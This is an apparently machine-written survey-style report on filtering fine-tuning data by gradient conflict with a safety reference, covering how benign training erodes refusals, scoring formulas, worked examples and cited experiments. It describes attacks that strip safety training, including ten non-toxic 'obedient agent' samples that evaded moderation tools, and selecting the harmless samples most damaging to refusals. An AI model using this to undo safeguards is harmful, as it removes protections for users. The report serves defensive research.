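# Filtering fine-tuning data by gradient conflict with safety, and its effect on task performance

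## How harmless training data can weaken a model's safety

Gradient-conflict filtering drops samples from a language model's fine-tuning data if the developer estimates that learning from them would make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The aim is to limit the damage to safety while keeping the improvement on the task. Researchers began to build such filters after finding in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data, such as general-knowledge questions with correct answers, can undo part of its safety training.

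### Fine-tuning, LoRA and refusal

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Later, in supervised fine-tuning, they use a much smaller set of prompts paired with the responses the model should give. They adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable.

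Training does this by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ with the desired response $y$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. For a longer response the losses of the single tokens add up.

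Training every parameter takes a lot of memory, so most experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a large parameter matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the model computes with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ instead of $W$. The rank $r$ sets how thin the added matrices are, and the ratio $\alpha/r$ scales their product. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two matrices added at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% of that.

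The models discussed here have already gone through safety training. Typically, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A model trained this way declines when a user asks how to build a bomb, but this behaviour depends on the same network that the next round of fine-tuning will change.

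### The finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the effect of that next round of training on two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Before and after this training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses with the worst grade.

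Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, and fine-tuning it on Dolly raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. The system prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the change. A higher learning rate and smaller batches made the damage worse. Deliberate attacks were still far more effective, and five passes over ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. The milder result was worrying because it needed no attacker, only a customer who wanted a better assistant and assumed the safety training would survive.

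Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations without choosing between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns other things, or the goals of being helpful and being harmless may conflict. They also tried mixing refusals into the training data. Adding 500 safety samples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the rate before fine-tuning, and using 1,000 samples did not lower it further.

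Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find the effect in newer models, but it varies by model. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained several small models with LoRA on 1,000 harmless samples. When the training data and test prompts were both in English, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-3-1B fulfilled rose from 30.2% to 65.5%. The share rose only slightly for Llama-3.2-1B, from 34.5% to 38.4%, and fell for Qwen3-0.6B, from 83.2% to 69.8%. Qwen3-0.6B probably did not become safer, since it also began to comply less with harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a possible sign that the model had become worse overall.

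The measured effect also depends on the test. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 random Alpaca samples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 11.25% to 25% on one set of test requests but fell slightly, from 8.62% to 6.55%, on another, the benchmark built by Qi and colleagues. Training on Dolly instead raised the rate on both. Training on narrower tasks can also increase harmful answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports increases for Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

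The loss of safety seems to come mostly from the content or format of the training responses rather than from further training itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B wrote its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly and was then fine-tuned on those answers. Safety fell far less than when the model was fine-tuned in the same way on the original answers. This is encouraging for attempts to solve the problem by choosing data.

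*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable in the activations, but a direction associated with complying rather than refusing shifted markedly. This suggests that the fine-tuned model can still recognize a harmful request but is more likely to answer it. The detailed analysis rests mainly on one model, so the finding may not hold for all models.

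### Measuring safety and task performance

Most of the papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, so lower is safer. Some call it a harmfulness rate or a compliance rate. A second model usually grades the responses. Testers may send the requests plain or add an attack designed to bypass refusal, and this choice can greatly change the ASR. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a large instruction set and measured an ASR of 11.7% with an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the request. After the same training, the ASR was 41.7% with an attack that approaches the harmful goal over several turns of conversation. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is more useful to compare models that one team trained and tested in the same way.

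A few papers instead use a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tested model's response to a reference model's. *SEAL* (2024), which presents an early method for selecting fine-tuning data with safety in mind, uses this measure. Because the win rate is relative, a model can beat a poor reference model on most prompts and still answer many harmful requests.

Neither number is enough alone, because a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero. Careful evaluations therefore also measure how much the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), often with prompts that sound dangerous but are not.

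A filter has to preserve task performance as well as safety, since skipping fine-tuning altogether would avoid the damage to safety but also give up any improvement on the task. Papers often call task performance "utility". For tasks with checkable answers, it is measured as accuracy, meaning the share of mathematics problems with the right final answer, or of programming problems for which the model's code passes the tests. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on programming, medical and mathematical data and tested each on a benchmark of the same kind. For open-ended tasks, a judge grades the quality of the responses.

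Testing whether a filter's choice of samples improves safety also requires a random-removal control, a model trained after discarding the same amount of data at random. Removing data can affect safety regardless of which samples are removed. If the number of passes stays fixed, there are fewer updates, and the model may end up closer to where it started, with more of its refusals intact and perhaps less of the task learnt. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses a random baseline of this kind, which samples uniformly at the same selection ratio as the filter, without a safety signal.

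As a control, Reddy and colleagues removed a random 20% of their training set. The attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B under the token-string attack fell from 11.7% to 9.7%, averaged over three runs. A filter that also reached 9.7% would have seemed to help slightly compared with training on the full set, even though its scoring did no better than random removal. On Qwen 3 1.7B, random removal raised the rate from 47.7% to 52%.

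Some of the change in harmfulness scores after fine-tuning is noise. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with only the random seed changed, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Comparing one run with a filter to one without therefore cannot show whether the filter caused a difference of a few hundredths.

### Why content filters miss these samples

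Screening training data for harmful text can miss examples that weaken a model's safety. Qi and colleagues tested several moderation tools on 100 harmful instructions from their deliberate attack. OpenAI's moderation interface flagged 17% of them, and two other tools flagged 4% and 6%. The low rates were partly due to weak tools, since their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100. But neither that judge nor any other system they tested flagged a set of ten examples that contained nothing toxic and trained the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Fine-tuning on that set removed most refusals.

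Ordinary data is even harder to screen. One Alpaca sample pairs a question about the three primary colours with the answer "red, blue and yellow". Even a good classifier should not flag it, because its content is harmless. Li and colleagues point out that safety classifiers such as Llama Guard are designed to catch clearly harmful content. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 benign samples can severely degrade a model's safety while escaping such detection entirely.

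The harm a sample does depends on how it changes a particular model, so a filter has to score that change. Reddy and colleagues make this argument for using gradients, which is worth the effort only because a small part of the data seems to cause most of the damage.

### Gradients, inner products and conflict

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers that give, for each trainable parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To lower the loss, training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses the average gradient of a batch of samples, but computing the gradient of a single sample shows which way that sample alone would push the model. Under LoRA, the list is much shorter because it covers only the small added matrices.

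To find out whether a training example's push on the model is bad for safety, researchers compare the example's gradient with a safety gradient. They compute the safety gradient from the loss on a small reference set of safe responses, for example refusals paired with harmful requests. A step against this gradient makes refusals more likely. Researchers compare the two gradients by taking their inner product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

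Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a safety gradient of $(-2, 1)$, and that a training sample had the gradient $(3, 1)$. Their inner product is $(-2)(3) + (1)(1) = -5$. For a small step on the sample, the change in the safety loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{safety}} \cdot g_{\text{sample}},$$

so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a rise of about 0.05. The model has learnt a little about the task and become slightly less likely to refuse. A negative inner product of this kind is what "conflict" means in this field. A sample with the gradient $(1, 2)$ would have an inner product of zero and leave the safety loss roughly where it was, while $(-1, 2)$ would give $+4$ and lower it. Some papers compute the reference gradient from unsafe responses instead, and then the signs reverse.

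The inner product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as their directions. If the first sample's gradient were $(30, 10)$, it would point in the same direction, but the inner product would be $-50$. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients removes this effect and gives the cosine, which runs from $-1$ for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to $+1$ for identical ones. The cosine is about $-0.71$ for both the original gradient and the longer one. The inner product is more useful for estimating how much harm a training step would do, while the cosine measures only how directly the sample opposes safety.

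Both estimates hold only for one small step from the model's current parameters. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way, so a sample that conflicts with safety at the start of training may not conflict with it at the end.

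## Why filters discard only the conflicting samples

Most filters based on these scores discard only the samples that conflict most with safety. They keep neutral samples and those that reinforce safety, even though both kinds can look irrelevant to the task. They do this because of how the effects of individual samples add up during training.

### From one training step to a score

Write $s$ for the safety gradient and $g_i$ for the gradient of sample $i$. A step on that sample alone moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$. Expanding the safety loss around the starting point gives

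$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta - \eta g_i) = L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) - \eta \langle g_i, s \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_i^{\top} H g_i + \dots$$

Here $\langle g_i, s \rangle$ is the inner product, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss, which describes its curvature. When $\eta$ is small, the $\eta^2$ term is much smaller than the one before it, and dropping it leaves the approximation that defines conflict.

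The inner product of an average is the average of the inner products, so for a step on a batch of $b$ samples

$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx -\frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \langle g_i, s \rangle.$$

Each sample contributes its own term to the formula, and a positive term can cancel a negative one. The same formula applies to anything else a developer wants to protect. In *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state it as a theorem about general abilities, such as arithmetic, that a model can lose while learning medicine or law.

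The effect of one step matters less to a developer than how much safer the finished model would be if the sample had never been in the training set. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sample's harmfulness as the model's expected safety after fine-tuning without the sample, minus its expected safety after fine-tuning with it. Measuring this directly would mean repeating the whole fine-tuning for every sample. The paper proves that, if the learning rate $\eta$ is small and constant and the updates are bounded, the difference equals $\eta$ times the average inner product over the course of training, plus an error of order $n\eta^2$, where $n$ is the number of steps.

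That error grows with $n\eta$ relative to the main term, so the estimate gets worse with longer training and higher learning rates. In a typical run by Hu and colleagues, with 1,100 samples, three passes, batches of eight and a learning rate of 0.0001, $n\eta$ is about 0.04. This is fairly reassuring, but the theorem gives only the order of the error, and the constant factor could be large.

If the reference gradient $u$ comes from unsafe responses, the signs reverse, and harmful samples have a positive $\langle g_i, u \rangle$. Reddy and colleagues use this kind of reference and remove the samples with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues compare samples with the gradient of a safety score, which is higher for a safer model. A positive inner product with that gradient also indicates a harmful sample.

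A safe and an unsafe reference are not equivalent, even with the sign reversed. A sample may make both safe and unsafe responses more likely, for instance by teaching a style of prose that they share. It then looks helpful against the safe reference and harmful against the unsafe one. Something like this may explain an odd result from Reddy and colleagues, who trained on an instruction set called Tulu 3. The filter removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two large collections of safety examples in the set, about twice the overall rate of 20%. The removed samples included plain refusals of harmful requests.

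### The origins in influence estimation

Researchers compared gradients this way before anyone did so for safety. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine-learning models in 2017, estimate how a model's behaviour depends on a single training example. They weight the example's gradient by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which is infeasible to compute for a large language model. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, omits the matrix and compares the gradients directly. Reddy and colleagues describe their scoring rule as in the spirit of TracIn.

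LESS, which Xia and colleagues published in 2024, chooses training data by gradient similarity. The developer supplies a small set of examples of the desired skill, and LESS keeps the training samples whose gradients are most similar to those of the examples. This works for the target skill but doesn't account for the effect on other skills. Zhang, Tian and colleagues used LESS to pick 10% of the training data in medicine, law and finance for Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model averaged 55.3% on tests in those fields, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on a random 10%. On general tests, it averaged 55.6%, compared with 59.0% for the model trained on the random selection.

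Using LESS with safe responses as the target set would keep only the samples most like refusals and discard most of the task data. Conflict filters therefore drop only the lowest-ranked samples.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the safety gradient is $s = (1, 0)$, so the first entry of a sample's gradient is its inner product with safety. The second entry measures how much the sample teaches the model about the task. The training set has five samples:

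- A: $(0.6, 0.8)$
- B: $(0, 1)$
- C: $(-0.2, 1)$
- D: $(-0.9, 0.4)$
- E: $(0.1, 0.9)$

Their average is $(-0.08, 0.82)$. Training on all five teaches the task and slightly raises the safety loss. The table compares ways of filtering them and gives the change in safety loss as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Samples kept | Average gradient | Change in safety loss | Total task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
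| All five | (−0.08, 0.82) | +0.08 | 4.1 |
| All but D | (0.125, 0.925) | −0.125 | 3.7 |
| All but C and D | (0.233, 0.9) | −0.233 | 2.7 |
| All but A and D | (−0.033, 0.967) | +0.033 | 2.9 |
| Only A and E | (0.35, 0.85) | −0.35 | 1.7 |

Dropping D alone makes the safety loss fall instead of rise. It removes 0.9 of conflict and loses 0.4 of task progress, the least of any sample. Dropping every sample with a negative score would also remove C, which is among the most useful samples for the task. That would remove only another 0.2 of conflict and lose another 1.0 of task progress.

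If a filter drops both extremes, A and D, the remaining data still conflicts with safety, because C pushes against it and E is too weak to offset C. If the filter keeps A, then A and E together push toward safety by 0.7, which is enough to offset the mild conflict from C. The main argument for one-sided filtering is that supportive samples offset the mild conflict of useful ones, so a developer who discards the supportive samples has to discard more of the useful ones too.

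The argument depends on the data containing enough supportive samples. Without A, the result would be similar to the row that drops both extremes, and the developer would have to remove C or accept some damage. The argument also depends on the conflict being concentrated in a few samples. If all five samples had scored −0.08, the average would have been just as bad, and there would have been no obvious sample to remove.

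Another weakness is that $s$ averages over many reference examples. One task sample might make the model more likely to refuse questions about weapons, while another makes it less likely to refuse questions about self-harm. Even if their scores cancel exactly, training on both could still leave the model worse at refusing questions about self-harm.

### When dropping both ends would make sense

Zhang, Tian and colleagues use a score that penalises both strong alignment and strong conflict with a reference gradient. Their orthogonality score is $1 - |\cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}})|$, where the reference gradient comes from 300 to 500 examples of general abilities. Because of the absolute value, cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 both give a score of 0.4. In the invented example, with safety as the reference, a cut-off of 0.5 would remove only A and D.

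Their theory seems to favour keeping the most supportive samples. They define the safe region as all gradients with a zero or positive inner product with the reference, which includes the supportive ones. They also prove that, to first order, the best selection maximises the sum of those inner products. Their full method partly compensates for discarding the most supportive samples by mixing general-knowledge samples back into training.

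The experiments also leave this question open, because none of the main ablations drops only the absolute value. They remove the added general samples, the orthogonality score or the learned selection policy. Without the added general samples, Qwen3-8B averages 71.2% on the general tests in the results table but 53.0% in the text, so it is unclear how well the two-sided score works alone.

There is, however, a situation in which symmetry would be right. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume for their analysis that the safety-trained model starts at the best possible point for safety. At such a point the safety loss has no slope. It curves upwards like a bowl, and the damage from a small move is

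$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the parameters and $F$ measures how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. A move along a sensitive direction does the same damage whichever way it goes.

This assumption changes the ranking of the filters in the example. If only the first direction is sensitive, the damage depends on the square of the average's first entry, which is 0.0064 for all five samples. One-sided filtering, which drops only D, would raise the square to 0.0156 and more than double the damage. Dropping both extremes, A and D, would lower it to 0.0011 and would be the better choice.

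How much room a model has to become safer probably depends on the model. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful requests that three models answered before any fine-tuning. It was 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 23.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so Mistral at least had plenty of room to become safer. They also found that the gradients for safety and for ordinary tasks are often negatively correlated. If a model were at a perfect safety optimum, its average safety gradient would be zero, and a filter that used that gradient could not identify conflicting samples.

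A non-zero gradient may overstate how much safety can improve, though, because a model that would already refuse in its own words can still lower its loss by learning the exact wording of the reference refusals. For a model that already refuses almost everything, the samples that support safety are therefore likely to help less than the first-order argument suggests.

### The other meaning of "one-sided"

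*Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "one-sided" in a different sense from this report, for methods that score and select the task samples but leave the safety reference set unchanged. This report calls that practice task-only selection. The paper's own method, DualSelect, selects both the safety references and the task samples.

Whether a filter discards samples from one end of its score or both is independent of whether its references change during training. The orthogonality filter of Zhang, Tian and colleagues discards samples from both ends, and it compares task samples with one fixed reference gradient. DualSelect changes its references during training and discards task samples from only one end.

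### Choosing the cut-off

A developer who decides to remove the most conflicting samples still has to choose a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff at zero, the natural boundary because the sign changes there, would lose sample C. The problem may be worse in practice, since many samples are likely to have scores close to zero. Springer and colleagues calculate that a random fine-tuning direction among $n$ parameters has a squared overlap of roughly $d/n$ with any chosen set of $d$ directions. With one safety direction and a million trainable parameters, a typical cosine would be about 0.001 in size, and about half of the cosines would be negative. Springer and colleagues stress that real gradients have far more structure than random directions. Even so, a cutoff at zero could discard a large part of the data because of tiny scores whose sign might flip with a different set of reference examples.

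A fixed removal budget does not rely on the sign. Reddy and colleagues remove 20% of the samples. Chen and colleagues keep samples until they contain 90% of the target tokens, which are the tokens in the responses the model learns to produce. Under a token budget, removing one long answer uses as much of the budget as removing many short ones. DualSelect also applies its budget within each batch, so whether it keeps a sample depends partly on the other samples in that batch.

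The drawback of a budget is that it removes the same share of a clean dataset as of a badly contaminated one. The right share is also hard to guess. When Reddy and colleagues varied it for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate under the token-string attack changed as follows:

| Share of samples removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
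| 40% | 39.0% |

At 40% removal, the whole benefit was gone. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a content filter behaved similarly because it had begun to remove data that supports safety. This fits the first-order argument, in which further removal does harm only once it reaches supportive samples. But the sweep includes no random-removal control at 40%. Removing a random 20% of the same model's data gave a result of 40.0%, so losing data could itself explain part of the rise.

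Hu and colleagues try to find the cut-off from the data. They first fine-tune on the full dataset and filter only if the resulting model fails a safety test. To filter, they fit one or two bell curves to the scores and use the fit to separate the harmful group from the rest. This method is easier to justify when a dataset contains a distinct harmful group. Ordinary task data may have no gap between the scores of harmful and harmless samples, in which case any cut-off is a matter of judgement.

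Filtering to a budget requires only a ranking of the samples, which is easier to get right than the size of each sample's effect. Reddy and colleagues say they leave out the curvature correction for this reason. However, even a correct ranking does not show how many of the top-ranked samples are harmful.

The inner product and the cosine can rank samples differently. Two more invented samples, F and G, have gradients $(-2, 4)$ and $(-0.3, 0.1)$. Their inner products with $s$ are −2 and −0.3, so F does more damage in one step. Their cosines are −0.45 and −0.95, so G ranks as worse by that measure. But F also contributes forty times as much to learning the task. The cosine is closer to a measure of damage per unit of learning, which matters if the developer would make up for removed samples with further training. Hu and colleagues use the inner product, and Chen and colleagues use the cosine.

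*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a filter that uses only gradient length. It keeps samples whose gradients are close to the median length, on the grounds that very long gradients reverse safety training and very short ones teach little. The filter needs no safety reference set, but it cannot distinguish a large harmful update from a large harmless one, an objection that Zhang, Tian and colleagues raise against selection by length in general. The five samples in the worked example have lengths between 0.91 and 1.02, so length gives no basis for singling out D.

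### What removal can cost the task

The most obvious drawback of discarding data is that the model has less to learn from. In experiments by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.6% on medical, legal and financial tests after training on all the data, and 57.9% after training on the 10% that their method selected. Training on a random 10% gave 47.9%, so their method recovered most of the loss but not all of it.

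The same experiment shows that a developer could easily give a filter too much credit for protecting other abilities. Training on the selected 10% of the data instead of all of it raised the average score on general tests from 53.1% to 62.0%, but training on a random 10% raised it to 59.0%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training on less data. Most safety filters remove only 10% or 20% of the data, so the effects of selecting data and of training on less of it should both be smaller for them.

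A filter may also remove most of the examples of one skill. If a skill makes up 5% of a training set and all its examples conflict with safety, a filter that removes 20% of the set could remove every one of them, and the average score on a broad benchmark would hardly change. Reddy and colleagues report removal rates that are uneven, though much less extreme. Their filter removed 7.9% of one mathematics collection and 19.4% of another. Within a collection of tasks written for invented characters, it removed requests for a Python function at 1.74 times the collection's average rate, or about 16% of them. A developer who cares about a narrow skill should check how many of its examples remain.

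Filters can also discard hard examples. A sample that the model gets badly wrong has a high loss and often a large gradient, so its inner product with the safety gradient tends to be large, whether positive or negative. If the sample conflicts with safety at all, it is likely to rank near the bottom. The filter in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* removes samples with very high loss as outliers before it computes any gradients.

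DualSelect also penalises difficulty. It ranks each task sample by

$$b_i = L_i - \mu \cos(g_i, g_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $L_i$ is the sample's loss and $\mu$ sets the weight of compatibility with safety, and it keeps the samples with the lowest values. If $\mu$ were 1, a hard sample with a loss of 2.0 and a cosine of +0.1 would score 1.9. An easy one with a loss of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.3 would score 0.8. The filter would drop the hard sample first, although it supports safety and the easy one conflicts. For noisy data this may be a good thing, since many samples with high loss are simply wrong. For a clean set of difficult mathematics problems it could remove what the model most needs to learn.

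### Where the estimate can fail

The theorem by Hu and colleagues averages the inner product over the parameters that the model passes through during training. To save time, they compute the inner product only once, at the start of training, and report that this works well in practice. They also prefer the start because once a model has fully learned a batch of harmful samples, removing one of them makes no difference, so each would look harmless.

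Reddy and colleagues found a case in which scoring samples before fine-tuning would have missed the harmful ones. Training a model on insecure computer code can make it behave harfully in conversations unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples with those of the harmful answers that such models produce, and calculated how often a random insecure sample scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% would be chance. The result was 86.5% in a Mistral model already trained on the insecure code, but 43.1% in the same model before that training. Reddy and colleagues think that this link is more indirect than ordinary safety damage and so depends more on the state of the model.

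Curvature is one reason why scores change. A sample may have a gradient exactly perpendicular to safety at the start, but the gradient turns as the parameters move. Springer and colleagues expand the path of training to second order:

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the start of training, $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes as the model's parameters change, and $t$ is training time. If $g$ has no component along the directions that matter for safety, the first term is harmless, but the second can still move the parameters in those directions, and this drift grows with $t^2$. Near a safety optimum, the damage grows with the square of the drift, so early in training it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen.

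Springer and colleagues conclude that gradient filtering accounts only for the start of a process that keeps changing. The argument is sound given its assumptions, but the experiments test only parts of it. They confirm that safety depends strongly on a few directions. They also show that a model's overlap with those directions roughly tracks how harmful it becomes when all parameters are trained, but not clearly under LoRA. The experiments did not measure the bending itself, which would have taken too much computation. A filter could also account for changes during training by recomputing its scores, as DualSelect does for each batch.

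The optimiser is another reason the score can differ from the effect of the actual training step. Chen and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient according to its recent size, but they score samples by their gradients before that rescaling. Rescaling can change the sign of the inner product. Let the safety gradient be $(2, 1)$ and the sample's gradient $(-0.1, 0.5)$. Their inner product is +0.3, so the sample appears to support safety. If the optimiser scaled both entries of the sample's gradient to the same size, the step would follow $(-1, 1)$, and the inner product would be −1. Hu and colleagues account for this by including the optimiser's transformation in their score.

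Results also depend on the reference examples and the loss computed from them. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this for a method that corrects the training update with a safety gradient and discards no samples. With ten reference examples and the usual loss on their responses, the fine-tuned model had a harmful score of 31.5. The score was 4.6 with the same examples and a loss that compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with those of the original safe model. The usual loss needed at least 100 examples to do as well.

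Hu and colleagues report that a single reference prompt is enough. Their safety score measures only whether the model would begin its answer with "I", as in a refusal, or with "Sure". Zhang, Ma and colleagues also find that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. The number of examples may therefore matter less than whether the loss separates the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. Chen and colleagues dispute that any fixed set of examples is enough, because they find that different task updates put different safety behaviours at risk.

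Even with accurate scores, a filter can miss damage that is spread across many samples. Ten thousand samples with an inner product of −0.001 each raise the safety loss about as much as eleven samples like D. A filter would easily find the eleven, but the ten thousand would look neutral, and removing them would remove most of the dataset. Repeated passes over the data add to the total damage, but the scores the developer computed at the start stay the same.

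Ordinary fine-tuning does show this slow accumulation. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the data and 14.5% after twenty. With data for writing database queries, the share reached 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty. We can't tell from these figures whether a few samples caused the rise or all of them contributed a little. Removing the worst samples would help much more if only a few were responsible.

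## Scoring samples between a harmful and a safe anchor

One way to test whether a few samples are responsible for the loss of safety is to train on only the most suspicious ones. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) did this with ordinary instruction data in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. Several later papers build on the score they used to select samples or compare their own methods with it.

### The score and its two anchors

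The method compares each training sample with two small reference sets, called anchors. One pairs harmful requests with harmful responses, and the other pairs the same requests with safe responses. A sample $z$ with gradient $g(z)$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle,$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient over the harmful responses (the unsafe-response gradient) and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average over the safe ones (the safety gradient). A high score marks a harmful sample.

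The loss is $-\log p$, so to first order a small step on $z$ changes the average of

$$\log \frac{p(\text{harmful response})}{p(\text{safe response})}$$

by $\eta$ times the score. The score therefore estimates how far one sample tips the model from refusing a request towards answering it. In practice He and colleagues scale the gradients to equal length first, because the raw ones favoured short samples for no clear reason. After that scaling the score is useful for ranking samples but no longer predicts the size of the change.

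Subtracting the inner product with the safe anchor removes from the score whatever harmful and safe responses have in common, such as a prose style. For example, suppose $g_{\text{harm}} = (-1, 2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 2)$. A sample with gradient $(0, 1)$ has an inner product of 2 with each anchor, so it scores zero. A sample with gradient $(-0.5, 0)$ scores $0.5 - (-0.5) = 1$. Using the harmful anchor alone would rank the first sample higher, even though training on it would not change the balance between harmful and safe responses.

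Something similar seems to happen with real data. With only the harmful anchor, training on the 100 highest-ranked Dolly samples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.9%, and training on the 100 lowest-ranked gave 47.9%, the reverse of the intended order. With both anchors, the rates were 53.3% and 17.5%. On Alpaca, adding the safe anchor changed the rates from 46.6% and 53.1% to 66.5% and 3.8%.

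Each anchor contains only ten examples. Those in the harmful anchor are about illegal activities and come from the openly harmful training set that Qi and colleagues used for their attack. The safe anchor pairs the same requests with responses from an aligned model such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of these responses are near-identical refusals, and others explain at more length why the model won't help.

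### Why only the first ten tokens

He et al. compute each gradient from the loss on the first ten tokens of the response, and found that gradients from these early tokens were more informative. A model usually shows within a few words whether it will refuse. It rarely gives instructions after opening with "I'm sorry", but probably will after opening with "1."

They tested this choice only lightly. In one comparison, the 100 highest-ranked samples gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten tokens and 44.8% with five. They report no result for whole responses in the same set of tests. The number of anchor examples made a larger difference. Using five harmful examples instead of ten cut the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%.

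### Training on the highest-ranked samples

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat. He et al. first used keywords to remove harmful prompts and explicit refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then chose 100 samples from each dataset and trained all the model's parameters on them for five passes. They gave the fine-tuned model 520 harmful instructions, and GPT-3.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses with a grade of 5, averaged over five runs.

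| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by the gradient score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 chosen by similarity of hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Full dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model answered none of the instructions. Fine-tuning it on 100 openly harmful samples raised its ASR to 65.8%, about as much as fine-tuning it on 100 harmless samples from Alpaca did.

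The best-known figure from the paper, an ASR of over 70%, comes from a simpler method that compares a sample's hidden states (the numbers inside the network after it has read the sample) with those for harmful examples. Reddy and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to the gradient score, which gave 66.5%. The gradient score was more reliable, though. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the hidden-state method ranked samples in the wrong order, with its top 100 giving an ASR of 18.3% and its bottom 100 giving 47.3%.

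The selected samples also made models other than the one used to select them less safe. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the 100 Alpaca samples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat gave an ASR of 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random samples. For Gemma-7B, the ASRs were 48.8% and 34.2%. These gaps are smaller than the gap for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which suggests that the effect depends partly on the model and partly on the data.

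### Lists, bullet points and mathematics

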